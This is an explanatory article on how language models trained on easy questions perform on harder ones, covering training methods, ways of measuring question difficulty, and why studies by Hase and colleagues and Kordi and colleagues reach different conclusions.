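# How question-answering models perform on questions harder than those they were trained on

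## What does it mean for a question to be harder than the training questions?

A question-answering model is a language model used to answer questions, whether or not it writes out its reasoning first. Developers can train it directly only on questions whose answers someone can supply or check, but users also ask it other questions, many of them harder. Easy-to-hard generalisation is how well a model answers hard questions when its training, after a first general phase, covered only easier ones.

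### How developers train a model to answer questions

In the general phase, called pretraining, an algorithm feeds a neural network an enormous amount of text and adjusts the network's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, so that it predicts each next token (a word or piece of a word) a little better. Most companies keep the details private, but the Allen Institute for AI publishes everything about its Olmo models, including the training data. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) reports up to 5.9 trillion tokens of pretraining, followed by another 100 billion tokens of selected text heavy in mathematics, code and general-knowledge questions. These early stages took about 47 days for the larger of the two models, and all the later training took about nine.

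A pretrained model can answer some questions without examples or task-specific training, and its score under these conditions is the zero-shot baseline. The easiest way to improve on that score is to put a few solved questions in the prompt before the real one, which leaves the network unchanged. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2024) counts this as a kind of training, and ten or fewer examples were enough for most of its main results.

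Supervised fine-tuning changes the model's weights. Developers collect questions with answers or worked solutions, and training on them raises the probability that the model produces those answers.

Reinforcement learning with checkable rewards needs no worked solutions, only a way to tell a right answer from a wrong one. *Tulu 3* (2024) introduced the method under the name "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards": the model gets a fixed reward if a checking program accepts its answer and zero otherwise. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek's account of its reasoning model, shows how this runs in practice. The model attempts each question 16 times. A program compares the final answer with the known one or, for code, runs it against test cases. Each attempt $i$ then gets an advantage

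$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_{16})}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_{16})}$$

where $r_i$ is its reward, and the training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and the others less so. Suppose 4 of the 16 are right and a right answer earns 1 (leaving aside a second reward for correct formatting). The mean is 0.25, each right attempt scores about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. If all 16 are wrong, every reward equals the mean and there is no signal at all, so questions far beyond the model contribute nothing to its training. Within its reach the method is powerful. DeepSeek's first version went from 15.6% to 77.9% on a 2024 mathematics competition without any human-written reasoning to copy.

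Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning both need correct answers or reliable checks, which are hardest to get for the questions people most want answered. Hase (2024), in *The unreasonable effectiveness of easy training data*, a blog post on the same research, says that only experts can answer some questions, and that even they often get some of these wrong. For sufficiently specialised physics problems, Hase and colleagues cite error rates as high as 40% among people who hold or are working towards a PhD.

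A later audit suggests that even carefully written exams have this problem. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026) covers 202 text-only physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a graduate-level test written by experts. The grading rejected 98 answers, but re-examination showed that the benchmark was at fault in 86 cases, the grader in 4 and the model in only 8. At least 43% of the 202 questions were therefore faulty, and an audit of rejected answers would miss any question where the model's answer matched a wrong key. These were test questions, but a developer who wanted training questions at the same level would have to get them from the same sort of expert.

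### Three senses of "harder"

A question can be harder because it requires knowledge that fewer people have. Hase and colleagues give a model third-grade science questions as examples and test it on college-level questions in physics, chemistry, biology, mathematics and computer science. The two sets can look alike, each with several options and one correct choice, and differ mostly in how many people could answer them correctly.

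A question can also be harder because it needs more steps of a familiar kind. In *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025) generated word problems about topics such as the number of animals in a zoo, and counted the arithmetic operations each one required. They pretrained small models from scratch on problems with 2 to 10 operations and tested them on problems with up to 20. A 15-step problem uses the same kinds of arithmetic as a 5-step problem, but it is harder because mistakes accumulate. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) explain in *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* that if the steps succeed independently, the chance of getting the whole chain right is the product of the chances for each step. A model that gets each step right 95% of the time would then complete 5 steps correctly about 77% of the time and 15 steps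 about 46% of the time.

Some harder questions have no known answer. *Easy-to-Hard Generalization* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2024) describes the practical situation as a large stock of solved problems beside a set of unsolved ones, and gives the Millennium Prize Problems, a list of famous questions in mathematics, as its example. The lack of an answer key for these questions affects testing as well as training. People may still be able to check an answer once somebody proposes it, as they often can with a proof, and this greatly affects what developers can do.

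Researchers use "easy-to-hard" for different mixtures of these kinds of difficulty. *Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?* (2026) uses it to mean the same procedure at greater complexity, such as training on 3-step planning and testing on 5-step planning. By that definition, the jump from third-grade to college science would hardly count. Sun and colleagues split competition mathematics by its published difficulty levels, with levels 1 to 3 as easy and 4 and 5 as hard. A level-5 problem presumably differs from a level-2 problem in both the knowledge and the number of steps it needs. Which questions are hard also often differs between models and people. So good performance on one kind of harder question is fairly weak evidence about performance on another.

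### Which training distribution?

In machine learning, test material is outside the training distribution when it differs from the training material in some relevant respect. This idea was reasonably clear when a network started from random weights and learned from a single dataset. But a pretrained model has at least two training distributions, the pretraining text and the data used in later training, and a question can be outside one and inside the other.

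In the third-grade-to-college experiment, college science is outside the distribution of the ten examples in the prompt, but quite possibly well inside the distribution of the pretraining text, which may include textbooks, lecture notes and the test questions themselves. Hase and colleagues acknowledge that they could not rule out the presence of the test questions, so they cannot be certain that their models were generalising at all rather than repeating memorised answers.

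*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) observes that broad pretraining makes many new tasks more familiar to a model, but also makes a model look robust when the benchmark merely resembles its pretraining data.

Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, searched Olmo 3's training data for "semantic duplicates", items worded differently from a test question but so similar in substance that learning to solve one is enough to solve the other. For example, a request to flatten a nested list appears as a differently worded program that does the same thing. They found at least one duplicate for every problem in MBPP, a set of basic programming exercises, and for 76% of the problems they checked from CodeForces, a programming-competition site. Those figures are lower bounds, because the search covered only 1% of the pretraining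 text along with the later training data. No single standard method for filtering test questions out of training data caught more than 6.5% of the duplicates.

The duplicates also raise scores. When Spiesberger and colleagues fine-tuned on rewritten versions of half the questions in MuSR, a test of multi-step reasoning, accuracy rose by about 20 percentage points on both halves, including the half with no duplicates in the fine-tuning data. At the rate of duplication they estimate for real training data, the gain on unseen questions was 10 to 11 points. Duplicates may be less of a problem for studies of hard questions, since harder CodeForces problems were less likely to have one than easier problems.

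Researchers can be sure what a model has already learned from if they control all of its training data. Zhang and colleagues do this with their arithmetic problems. *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) notes how hard it is to define truly unfamiliar data for a heavily pretrained model, so it trains one from scratch on simple stories with no spelling mistakes and then tests it on stories with typing errors. Wang and colleagues use ordinary pretrained models but invent algebraic systems that should not appear in any pretraining text. Controlling all the training data makes experiments less realistic. Zhang and colleagues' models were trained only on arithmetic stories and have 100 million weights, compared with 70 billion for the main model in Hase and colleagues' experiments. Researchers who want to study capable models on real questions have to accept some doubt about what was in those models'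 training data.

### Elicitation or learning

If ten third-grade questions improve a model's answers to college questions, the college science must already have been in the model, since the ten questions don't contain it. Hase and colleagues explain their results as elicitation, which means getting a model to use an ability it already has rather than teaching it a new one. They also considered whether the examples only show the model what format to answer in. To test this, they wrote trivially simple examples in the right format. Scores still varied with the difficulty of the examples, so format cannot fully explain the results.

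Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, try to put a number on how much a model already has. They define the complexity $C(T_\delta)$ of a task $T$ at score $\delta$ as the length of the shortest program that reaches that score, and $C(T_\delta \mid \theta)$ as the same length when the program may use a model's weights $\theta$. The difference,

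$$I(T_\delta;\theta) = C(T_\delta) - C(T_\delta \mid \theta),$$

is the information the model contains about the task. Nobody can compute the shortest program exactly, but any program that works gives an upper limit. For some of their tasks (they tried mathematical reasoning, translation and instruction following) an add-on of about 151 kilobytes was enough for strong performance, roughly the size of one photograph. Pretraining alone made strong scores possible, though reaching them could take megabytes or gigabytes of further information. The later training stages cut that dramatically.

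The idea that a model "already has" an ability still needs a definition. A language model gives nearly every string of text some tiny probability, so in a strict sense it can already produce every correct proof. Li and Liu (2026), in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, define a model's accessible support as the set of behaviours it can produce within a finite budget of attempts and computation. Training that makes behaviours in that set more frequent is elicitation, and training that enlarges the set is creation. Neither supervised fine-tuning nor reinforcement learning is automatically one or the other.

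How much reinforcement learning can improve a model's answers depends heavily on the probability of a right answer before training. Suppose training maximises reward $R$ while a penalty of strength $\beta$ keeps the model near its starting point $p_0$. The best possible result gives answer $y$ to question $x$ with probability proportional to $p_0(y \mid x)\,e^{R(x,y)/\beta}$. With a reward of 1 for right answers, 0 for wrong ones and $\beta = 0.1$, training multiplies the odds of a right answer by about 22,000. A model that was right once in a thousand attempts ends up right about 96% of the time, but one that was right once in a trillion ends up right only about once in 45 million. In practice, the model also has to produce a right answer during training before that answer can be rewarded. At one success per thousand attempts, a batch of 16 attempts contains a success less than 2% of the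 time.

Wang and colleagues prefer the term "new capability". In their example, training raises the success rate on single steps from 30% to 70%, which raises the success rate on a five-step problem from 0.24% to about 17%. Before training, the model could sometimes do each step, but for practical purposes it could not solve the whole problem. Whether to call this change elicitation seems largely a choice of words. It is more useful to report how many attempts the original model would have needed to solve the problem.

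Textbooks cover college science, so a model may have learned it in pretraining and need only elicitation. The pretraining text doesn't contain the answer to an open problem, although it may contain parts of the answer. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) warn in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* that human-level ability may have been artificially easy to elicit in their experiments, because their models had learned from text full of human-level performance.

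### What the studies compare

A strong model may do well on hard questions without further training, so its score alone doesn't show how much training helped. Hase and colleagues compare three versions of the same model on the same hard questions: the zero-shot baseline, a version trained on easy questions and a version trained on hard ones. When they fit weights, both trained versions get 160 questions, so that neither has more data.

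Suppose the baseline scores 50%, the model trained on easy questions scores 58%, and the model trained on hard questions scores 60%. Easy training then gains 8 of the 10 points that hard training gains, so the supervision gap recovered, the measure built on this comparison, is 80%. If the baseline were 57%, the same 58% would mean that easy training had added only one point. Comparing with the baseline also shows whether training made the model worse. Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, found that this can happen when the training questions differ greatly in difficulty from the test questions.

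The version trained on hard questions is a reference point that other models can outperform. Sun and colleagues chose not to report a ratio of this kind because some of their models trained only on easier problems did better than models trained on the full range. The comparison also requires correct answers to the hard questions, both to train the third version and to grade all three, so nobody can run it on open problems. Hase and colleagues say their findings may not extend to unsolved scientific questions.

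Weak-to-strong studies have a similar aim, but they train on unreliable answers to questions as hard as the test questions, whereas easy-to-hard studies train on reliable answers to easier questions. Burns and colleagues, at OpenAI, fine-tuned a small model on correct answers, had it label new questions, and then trained a much larger model on those labels, mistakes included. They compared the larger model's performance with that of the same model trained on correct labels. The small model stands in for a human supervisor whose judgement is no longer good enough.

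The two designs can fail in different ways. What a model learns from easy questions may not carry over to hard ones. Training on a weak supervisor's labels may teach the strong model to reproduce the supervisor's errors. These are harder to correct for than random errors because they depend on the question. A developer who has fallible experts label graduate-level physics problems is closer to the weak-to-strong case, even if the developer only meant to buy hard training data.

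The two families also measure progress from different starting points. Burns and colleagues use the performance gap recovered, which starts from the weak supervisor's score. Hase and colleagues criticise that choice and start from the strong model's zero-shot score. Suppose the weak supervisor scores 40%, the strong model scores 55% both before and after training on the weak labels, and training on correct labels would have raised its score to 60%. The performance gap recovered is 75%, even though training on the weak labels did not improve the strong model's score.

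## How is the difficulty of a question measured?

Researchers have to sort questions by difficulty before they can compare training on easy ones with training on hard ones. They can assess how hard each question is for people, record how often models answer it correctly, or generate the questions themselves and count the steps in each solution. These methods often rank the same questions quite differently.

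### Measures based on people

Hase and colleagues used six human measures of difficulty across four public datasets, though no dataset had all six. Grade level is the stage of schooling at which a student would normally be able to answer the question. An expert rating is a specialist's judgement on a short scale, such as 1 to 3. Cognitive skill is the question's level in Bloom's taxonomy, an educational classification that runs from remembering a fact to evaluating an argument. The other three measures are the number of words in the question, characters in the answer, and reasoning steps in a human-written solution.

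Grade level mostly shows when a topic is first taught, so it captures specialised knowledge better than difficult reasoning. For example, a college course can start with a trivial definition. Student results give some support to expert ratings. *Take Out Your Calculators* (2026) compared experts' labels with results from NAEP, the American national school tests, and students consistently did better on "easy" questions than on "hard" ones. But three labels can't rank the questions within a level. Language models are a doubtful substitute for the experts. When GPT-4o was asked what percentage of students would answer correctly, its estimates were almost unrelated to the real figures.

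Difficulty is easy to measure with a count, such as answer length or the number of reasoning steps, but the count can be meaningless. In StrategyQA, a set of yes/no trivia questions, sorting by answer length would only separate the "yes" answers from the "no" answers. Counting reasoning steps makes more sense because mistakes accumulate, but the count depends on how finely the solution's writer divided it up, and a routine subtraction counts as much as a clever insight.

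Hase and colleagues found fairly low correlations between their measures of difficulty. Even so, the accuracy of their main model, Llama-2-70B, fell as difficulty rose on nearly every measure (the exception was answer length in MMLU, a multiple-choice exam). They conclude that the measures capture different aspects of difficulty. This is plausible, but average accuracy can fall even when a measure is a poor predictor of results on individual questions. If a model gets 80% of the "easy" half of a dataset right and 70% of the "hard" half, the correlation between the easy/hard label and whether the model answers correctly is only about 0.12, so the label is nearly useless for predicting whether the model will get a particular question right.

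### Measures based on structure

Researchers who generate their own questions can set the difficulty directly. *Rethinking Easy-to-Hard* (2026) uses arithmetic word problems with a known number of inference steps. It also uses "knights and knaves" puzzles, in which some characters always lie, the others always tell the truth, and the solver has to work out who is who. Each extra character doubles the number of possible answers. *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) varies the number of disks in the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving a stack of disks between pegs. With $n$ disks, the shortest solution has $2^n - 1$ moves, which is 7 moves for 3 disks and 1,023 for 10.

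These measures are exact and need no annotators. They work well for comparing two sizes of the same puzzle but poorly for comparing different puzzles. The Tower of Hanoi, for example, has a very long solution, but a simple rule generates every move. *Recurrent Reasoning on Symbolic Puzzles with Sequence Models* (2026) argues that how well a model can learn a puzzle also depends on how many moves are possible and how local each move's effect is.

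Making a puzzle bigger can also make it impossible. In River Crossing, pairs of actors and agents cross a river by boat, and no actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is there too. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) notes that a solution exists only if the boat holds at least four people or the number of pairs is at most $2k-1$, where $k$ is the boat's capacity. The puzzle therefore has no solution with six pairs and a three-person boat, and a model's failure to solve it is not evidence about the model's ability.

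### Measures based on models

The most direct measure of a question's difficulty for a model is the model's success rate over several attempts. In *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026), Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues used 50 attempts per question for small models and 5 for a larger, more expensive one. They point out that difficulty depends on what counts as success. A model that is right 30% of the time will probably fail on a single attempt, but it has an 83% chance of being right at least once in five independent attempts. *Thinking Past the Answer* (2026) instead measures difficulty by the length of the shortest stretch of written reasoning the model needs to reach the correct answer.

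Loss, $-\log p$, is a finer measure because it uses the probability $p$ that the model assigns to the correct answer. With natural logarithms, the loss is about 0.1 when that probability is 90% and 2.3 when it is 10%. For minimum description length, the seventh measure in their study, Hase and colleagues trained four models of roughly 7 billion weights on between 5 and 900 questions and averaged the probability that the models gave to the correct answer across those training sizes. A question is hard on this measure if smaller models still do badly on it after seeing many similar ones. The measure is uninformative when the smaller models do very badly on the whole task, so Hase and colleagues left it out of their correlations for GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems.

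All of these measures are relative to particular models, and all of them require a known correct answer.

### Item response theory

Averaging success over many models makes the result less dependent on any one of them, but the average still depends on which models took part. Item response theory, which test designers developed for school and university exams, deals with this by estimating the difficulty of the questions and the ability of the test-takers together. In its simplest form, the Rasch model, the probability that model $j$ answers question $i$ correctly is

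$$P_{ij} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta_j-\beta_i)}}$$

where $\theta_j$ is the model's ability and $\beta_i$ is the question's difficulty. A model with ability 1 has a 73% chance on a question of difficulty 0, a 50% chance at difficulty 1 and a 27% chance at difficulty 2. Only the gap between ability and difficulty matters, and each extra unit of difficulty divides the odds of success by about 2.7.

Fitting the Rasch model means estimating each question-answering model's ability and each question's difficulty by finding the values that best explain the recorded right and wrong answers. If 60% of strong models answer one question correctly and 60% of weak models answer another correctly, the first question gets the higher difficulty estimate. When every model has answered every question, though, the Rasch model ranks the questions in the same order as a count of how many models got each one right.

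Kordi and colleagues applied this to six datasets. Running thousands of models would have cost too much, so they collected existing results from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public site that tested models on standard benchmarks. Each dataset had results from between 4,354 and 5,870 models. They rated every question and divided each dataset into ten equal bins, from easiest to hardest. Refitting the ratings with a random quarter of the models put the questions in almost the same order, with rank correlations of at least 0.998. Two newer models that were not used to produce the ratings also did worse on the harder bins.

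More elaborate versions of the theory add more numbers for each question. One, called discrimination, measures how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. Others account for lucky guesses or put a ceiling on even the best models' chance of answering correctly. Kordi and colleagues tried these versions but went back to the Rasch model because the extra numbers allowed several explanations for the same failures. With a ceiling included, for example, questions that no model could answer ended up in the middle of the difficulty scale.

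### How well do human and model difficulty agree?

Kordi and colleagues compared their ratings with human measures using Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings are identical, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when one reverses the other. The highest correlations were 0.56 for answer length in MATH, a set of competition problems, and 0.49 for the number of reasoning steps in GSM8K. Most were below 0.3, and some were negative, such as −0.08 for the number of steps in MATH. That figure may understate the relationship, since the leaderboard used only Level 5 problems, the hardest in the dataset, and correlations tend to shrink when the range of difficulty is narrow.

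A question's grade level does not always match its measured difficulty. In ARC, a set of school science questions, a third-grade question about what happens to a rolling ball when a force pushes it in the direction it is already moving landed in the hardest bin. An eighth-grade question about the harm a dam can do to a river landed in the easiest. A high-school statistics question about the sample size for a poll also ranked among the hardest. The standard formula gives 1,536.6, and the options include both 1,536 and 1,537, so the difficulty may lie in remembering to round up. One of the easiest questions for models was a postgraduate question about "High Power Impulse Magnetron Sputtering", where one of the options mentions short, intense pulses.

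Grade levels and step counts only approximate how hard people find a question. Difficulty values from real students' results are a better measure. In *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared such values with those they got by fitting a Rasch model to the answers of 21 language models.

| Test | Rank correlation with student difficulty | Hardest third for students: share that over 90% of models solved | Easiest third for students: share that fewer than half of models solved |
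|---|---|---|---|
| US medical licensing | 0.13 | 70.4% | 0.0% |
| Cambridge English reading | 0.31 | 22.1% | 0.4% |
| SAT reading and writing | 0.30 | 25.5% | 0.0% |
| SAT maths | 0.39 | 32.2% | 1.3% |

The correlations are again weak, but the low figure for medicine is partly a ceiling effect. More than 90% of the models answered the same three quarters or so of the medical questions correctly, which leaves little difference in difficulty to measure. Models also found many of the students' hardest questions easy, but there were very few questions that students found easy and most models failed. Cases like the rolling ball may therefore be less typical than they look.

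Human difficulty ratings agree somewhat more closely with model performance in competition mathematics. *RIDE* (2025) reports a correlation of −0.52 between human ratings and models' average accuracy, where −1 would be a perfect match. Its own difficulty scores, estimated by applying item response theory to 35 models' answers, had a correlation of 0.34 with human ratings.

### Is one number enough?

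The Rasch model assumes that a question that is harder for one model is harder for all of them. Luo, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Model–Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM*, analyzed 1,348 models on BBH, a collection of reasoning tasks that Kordi and colleagues also rated. Two of the models differed by only 14 correct answers out of 5,761, yet on 2,158 questions exactly one of them was right. Such disagreements can occur under the Rasch model, because it predicts only the probability of a correct answer. If two models were each right on a random 56% of the questions, exactly one would be right on about 2,800 of them.

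Systematic patterns in models' answers are a bigger problem. In one BBH task, a model was right on all 122 questions whose answer was "yes" and on none of the 128 whose answer was "no", presumably because it always chose "yes". Another model had the opposite results. A single difficulty value per question can't describe both models, and some of the BBH ratings may partly reflect which answer weak models tend to give.

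*Zipbench* (2026) found that, on four benchmarks with 20 models each, every model did well on the easier questions and badly beyond some difficulty threshold, and that the models differed mainly in where the threshold lay. *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning* (2026), however, describes planning tasks with two difficulty values per question. A single difficulty value per question is probably reasonable for a broad benchmark, but it can mislead on a narrow task.

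### Difficulty inside the model

Some researchers look for signs of difficulty in a model's activations, the numbers its layers compute as it processes a question. They fit a linear probe, a weighted sum of the activations, to predict a difficulty score. Lugoloobi and Russell (2025), in *LLMs Encode How Difficult Problems Are*, did this for 60 models. Their best probes reached a correlation of 0.88 with human-based difficulty scores on competition problems, but only 0.58 with model-based scores on GSM8K. The questions also differed, so the gap may not be due only to the type of score.

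Lugoloobi and colleagues then predicted both kinds of difficulty for the same competition problems, using the model's activations from before it had written anything. The predictions correlated more strongly with human difficulty, based on how students had done (0.83 to 0.87), than with the model's own success rate (0.40 to 0.64). Much of the information about human difficulty is in the wording, since a simple method that used only which words a problem contained reached a correlation of 0.72 to 0.74.

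GPT-OSS-20B, one of the models, solved more problems when it used more reasoning, but the correlation for its own success rate fell from 0.58 to 0.40. It also wrote more on problems that students found hard, even when it could solve them reliably. Lugoloobi and colleagues conclude that human and model difficulty diverge as models improve. But part of the fall in correlation could be a statistical effect. This model made only five attempts per question, and a strong model will often get all five right, which leaves many ties in the ranking.

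Civelli, Bernardelle and colleagues (2026), in *A Shared Geometry of Difficulty in Multilingual Language Models*, translated the competition problems into 20 more languages and found that probes trained in one language worked nearly as well in others. Their difficulty scores come from students' results, although they describe their subject as difficulty according to the model. They tested only four models, each with 8 billion weights or fewer, on one kind of mathematics. A probe that predicts difficulty doesn't prove that the model uses that information.

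Probes that predict whether a model's reasoning will succeed have a related problem. *It's the Problem, Not the Path* (2026) observes that most studies of these probes did not control for difficulty. The probes may be detecting that a question is easy rather than that a particular line of reasoning is going well.

### What this means for easy-to-hard experiments

If a researcher trains a model on third-grade science and tests it on eighth-grade science, the rolling-ball question counts as easy training material and the dam question as a hard test, although the dam question was much easier for the leaderboard models. With enough questions like these, a good test score would show little about how the model performs on questions that are hard for it. Hase and colleagues mostly used human measures, while Kordi and colleagues used model-based ratings, and each result holds only for the measure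 used. This difference is one possible reason why Hase and colleagues were much more optimistic about easy training data.

Kordi and colleagues consider human-based measures of difficulty poorly suited to studying language models. I think that is too strong for a developer's purposes, because a question's difficulty for humans determines whether people can label it correctly. Difficulty for models is the better guide to where a model will fail. Neither kind of difficulty can be measured in the usual way for an unsolved research problem.

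## Does training on easy questions help on hard ones as much as training on hard ones?

It sometimes does. In the best-known experiments, a handful of easy questions improved a model's answers to hard ones almost as much as hard questions did. Later experiments, with newer models and finer levels of difficulty, found much smaller benefits, and training on easy questions sometimes made a model worse at hard ones. It is hard to be sure why the results disagree, because the experiments differ in several ways. Some explanations fit the evidence better than others.

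### The supervision gap recovered

As a formula, the supervision gap recovered is

$$\text{supervision gap recovered}=\frac{\text{easy}-\text{zero-shot}}{\text{hard}-\text{zero-shot}}$$

where all three scores are on the same hard questions. Zero-shot, easy and hard scores of 50%, 58% and 60%, the earlier example, give 80%. Now suppose the three scores are 50%, 50.2% and 51%. The result is 0.2/1, or 20%, which looks like a failure of easy training. But the model trained on easy questions is now only 0.8 points behind the model trained on hard ones, compared with 2 points before. Neither kind of training helped much, and the ratio hides this.

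The ratio also becomes very noisy when hard training adds little. On a test of 600 questions, a score near 50% has a standard error of about 2 points, so a measured gain of 1 point could easily reflect a true benefit of zero or less. Dividing by such an uncertain number can give almost any result.

### The early optimistic result

Hase and colleagues made this comparison on school science questions from ARC, high-school and college questions in five MMLU subjects, StrategyQA trivia and GSM8K word problems. Their models had 7 billion to about 70 billion weights. They used three forms of training. The lightest was putting 8 or 10 solved examples in the prompt. The second was fitting a linear probe to score each answer option, which left the model unchanged. The third was QLoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains a small number of added ones, here for only about a dozen updates.

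These are the results for Llama-2-70B with examples in the prompt:

| Dataset | Easy examples | Hard examples and test questions | Supervision gap recovered | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC | Grades 3–5 | Grade 8 | 96% | 86% to 106% |
| MMLU science | High school | College | 97% | 38% to 156% |
| StrategyQA | 1–2 facts to combine | 4–5 facts | 72% | −21% to 165% |
| GSM8K | 2–3 steps | 6–11 steps | 79% | 19% to 139% |

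Hase and colleagues report in summary that easy training recovers 70 to 100% of the gap. The estimate for ARC is fairly precise, but those for the other three datasets are not. The StrategyQA interval ranges from easy training doing slight harm to it helping much more than hard training. The researchers tested only whether the recovered share differs from zero, which is a much weaker claim than easy training being as good as hard training. For MMLU and StrategyQA, even that result narrowly misses the usual significance threshold (p = 0.08). The estimates for the three less precise datasets are tighter, at 87% to 100%, when the test includes questions of all difficulties, but many of those questions are easy.

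The result held up in several other versions of the experiment. On MMLU, the recovered share was close to 100% for Llama-2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. With QLoRA, the share stayed between 70% and 100% on every dataset except GSM8K, where easy training did worse.

A model can have a high share and still get many of the hard questions wrong. Hase and colleagues gave Mixtral-8x7B examples from third grade, eighth grade, high school or college. Its accuracy on college science stayed between 52.8% and 55.3% whichever level the examples came from, so it got nearly half the questions wrong. On the hardest GSM8K problems, Llama-2-70B scored between 24% and 28% whether its examples were easy, medium or hard.

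Easy examples helped less the further they were below the test questions in difficulty. When Llama-2-70B was tested on college science, high-school examples recovered 97% of the gap and eighth-grade examples 74%. Third-grade examples still recovered 57%, with only ten questions. The third- and eighth-grade examples came from ARC and the high-school ones from MMLU, so the style of the questions changed along with their difficulty.

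### When easy questions are the better buy

If easy questions are nearly as good as hard ones for training, a developer with a fixed budget may do better by buying more easy questions. Hase and colleagues tested this with linear probes trained on between 10 and 320 questions, assuming that a hard question costs twice as much as an easy one. For the same money, probes trained on easy questions scored higher on hard tests more often than not.

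Hase and colleagues then added wrong labels to the training data, mislabelling hard questions twice as often as easy ones. On MMLU, training on easy questions worked better than training on hard ones once 10% of the easy labels and 20% of the hard labels were wrong. Such error rates are realistic. They cite an estimated expert accuracy of about 90% on MMLU and at most 72% on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions.

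The assumption about cost has less support. Hase and colleagues point out that their MMLU subjects contain 1,143 high-school questions and 603 college ones, but these counts don't show what each question cost. A research-level question probably costs well over twice as much as an easy one, which would strengthen the case for training on easy questions. But developers would still need enough labeled hard questions to test whether that training worked.

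### What ten easy examples could be doing

Hase and colleagues suggest that a model may represent internally whether a statement is true, and that a few easy questions with correct answers could elicit advanced knowledge by encouraging the model to answer according to that representation. If the representation works the same way for simple and advanced statements, the difficulty of the examples shouldn't matter much.

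Results on GSM8K show how large the effect of elicitation can be. Across problems of all difficulties, Llama-2-70B scored 4.8% with no examples and 56.2% with eight, and eight word problems can't have taught it arithmetic. Some of the gain may have come from learning how to set out an answer, because this was a base model, pretrained but not yet trained to follow instructions. Hase and colleagues checked the effect of format only on MMLU and StrategyQA, not on GSM8K.

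They caution that the test questions may have been in the pretraining data, which is particularly important for this comparison. If a model has memorised the answers, any training that gets it to answer will work, so easy examples will look as good as hard ones. They recommend repeating the experiment with private questions, or with questions written after the model's pretraining data was collected.

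### Ten levels instead of two

The study by Kordi and colleagues covered seven models from the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families, with 1 to 14 billion weights. Unlike Llama-2-70B, these models had already been trained by their developers to follow instructions and answer questions. Kordi and colleagues trained a copy of each model on one of a dataset's ten difficulty bins, tested it on the other nine and subtracted the zero-shot score for each bin. The training adjusted every weight and went through the bin five times.

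Training helped mostly on bins close in difficulty to the training bin. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, training on the easiest bin helped with other easy questions, but performance dropped quickly in the harder half of the dataset. When the gap in difficulty between training and test questions was wide enough, scores fell below the zero-shot baseline. This happened in both directions. On BBH, for example, models trained on the hardest bins got worse at easy questions.

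On ARC, training on any difficulty bin had almost no effect. On GSM8K, the Qwen models improved moderately across difficulty levels, but the Llama models did not improve on most bins.

The individual figures are uncertain because a GSM8K bin has about 130 questions and a MuSR bin about 75, so chance can shift a score by several points. Kordi and colleagues also used a single random seed, while Hase and colleagues used five. But the same general pattern appeared in models of different sizes from two families, so it is unlikely to be only noise. Wrong answer keys don't seem to explain it either, since a manual check of the hardest GSM8K bin found five mislabelled questions, less than 4% of the bin.

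Some of the losses may have little to do with difficulty. If an easy BBH bin has mostly "yes" answers because weak models tend to answer "yes", five passes through it could teach a model to answer "yes" regardless of the question. Kordi and colleagues also limited answers to 256 tokens during testing. Hard problems often need longer solutions, so training that changed the length of a model's answers could change its score on hard questions without changing how well it reasons.

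### Why do the two studies disagree?

Kordi and colleagues attribute much of the disagreement to the use of human measures of difficulty. If grade level has little to do with how hard a question is for a model, the "easy" and "hard" training sets are about equally hard for it. Easy training will then recover nearly the whole gap without showing that models generalize from easy questions to hard ones. This is a good objection to the ARC and MMLU results, but Hase and colleagues also sorted questions by the loss of smaller models, and easy training still recovered a large share of the gap.

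Fine-tuning on easy questions can also make models worse on harder ones when difficulty is measured by the number of operations. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Data Difficulty and the Generalization–Extrapolation Tradeoff in LLM Fine-Tuning*, generated arithmetic word problems and first trained a model on problems with 2 to 8 operations. They then fine-tuned copies of it, each on problems of a single difficulty, and tested them on problems with up to 20 operations. Copies fine-tuned on relatively easy problems improved on easy ones but got worse on harder ones, much as in Kordi and colleagues' experiments. So the choice of difficulty measure probably doesn't fully explain the losses.

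The difference in difficulty between training and test questions explains more of the disagreement. Both studies found that training helps less as this difference grows. Hase and colleagues mostly compared two or three broad groups, while Kordi and colleagues could train on the easiest tenth of questions and test on the hardest. But this doesn't fully explain why one result is positive and the other negative. Hase and colleagues found that training on third-grade examples still recovered more than half of the performance gap on college science, whereas Kordi and colleagues saw scores drop below the baseline.

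Both studies start from the zero-shot score, but Kordi and colleagues left out results for training and testing on the same bin, because the questions would have been identical. They therefore have no exact equivalent of the "hard" score in the formula. Their experiments show whether training on easy questions helps on hard ones, but only indirectly whether training on hard questions would have helped more. On ARC, even training on neighbouring bins gave almost no gain, so the numerator and denominator of the supervision gap recovered would both be close to zero.

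The starting models also differ. A base model can gain a lot from a few examples of any kind, as its jump on GSM8K shows. The developers of an instructed model have already trained it to use most of its ability, so more easy questions may not help. If so, the two results are compatible, because easy questions help mainly when a model has ability it isn't yet using.

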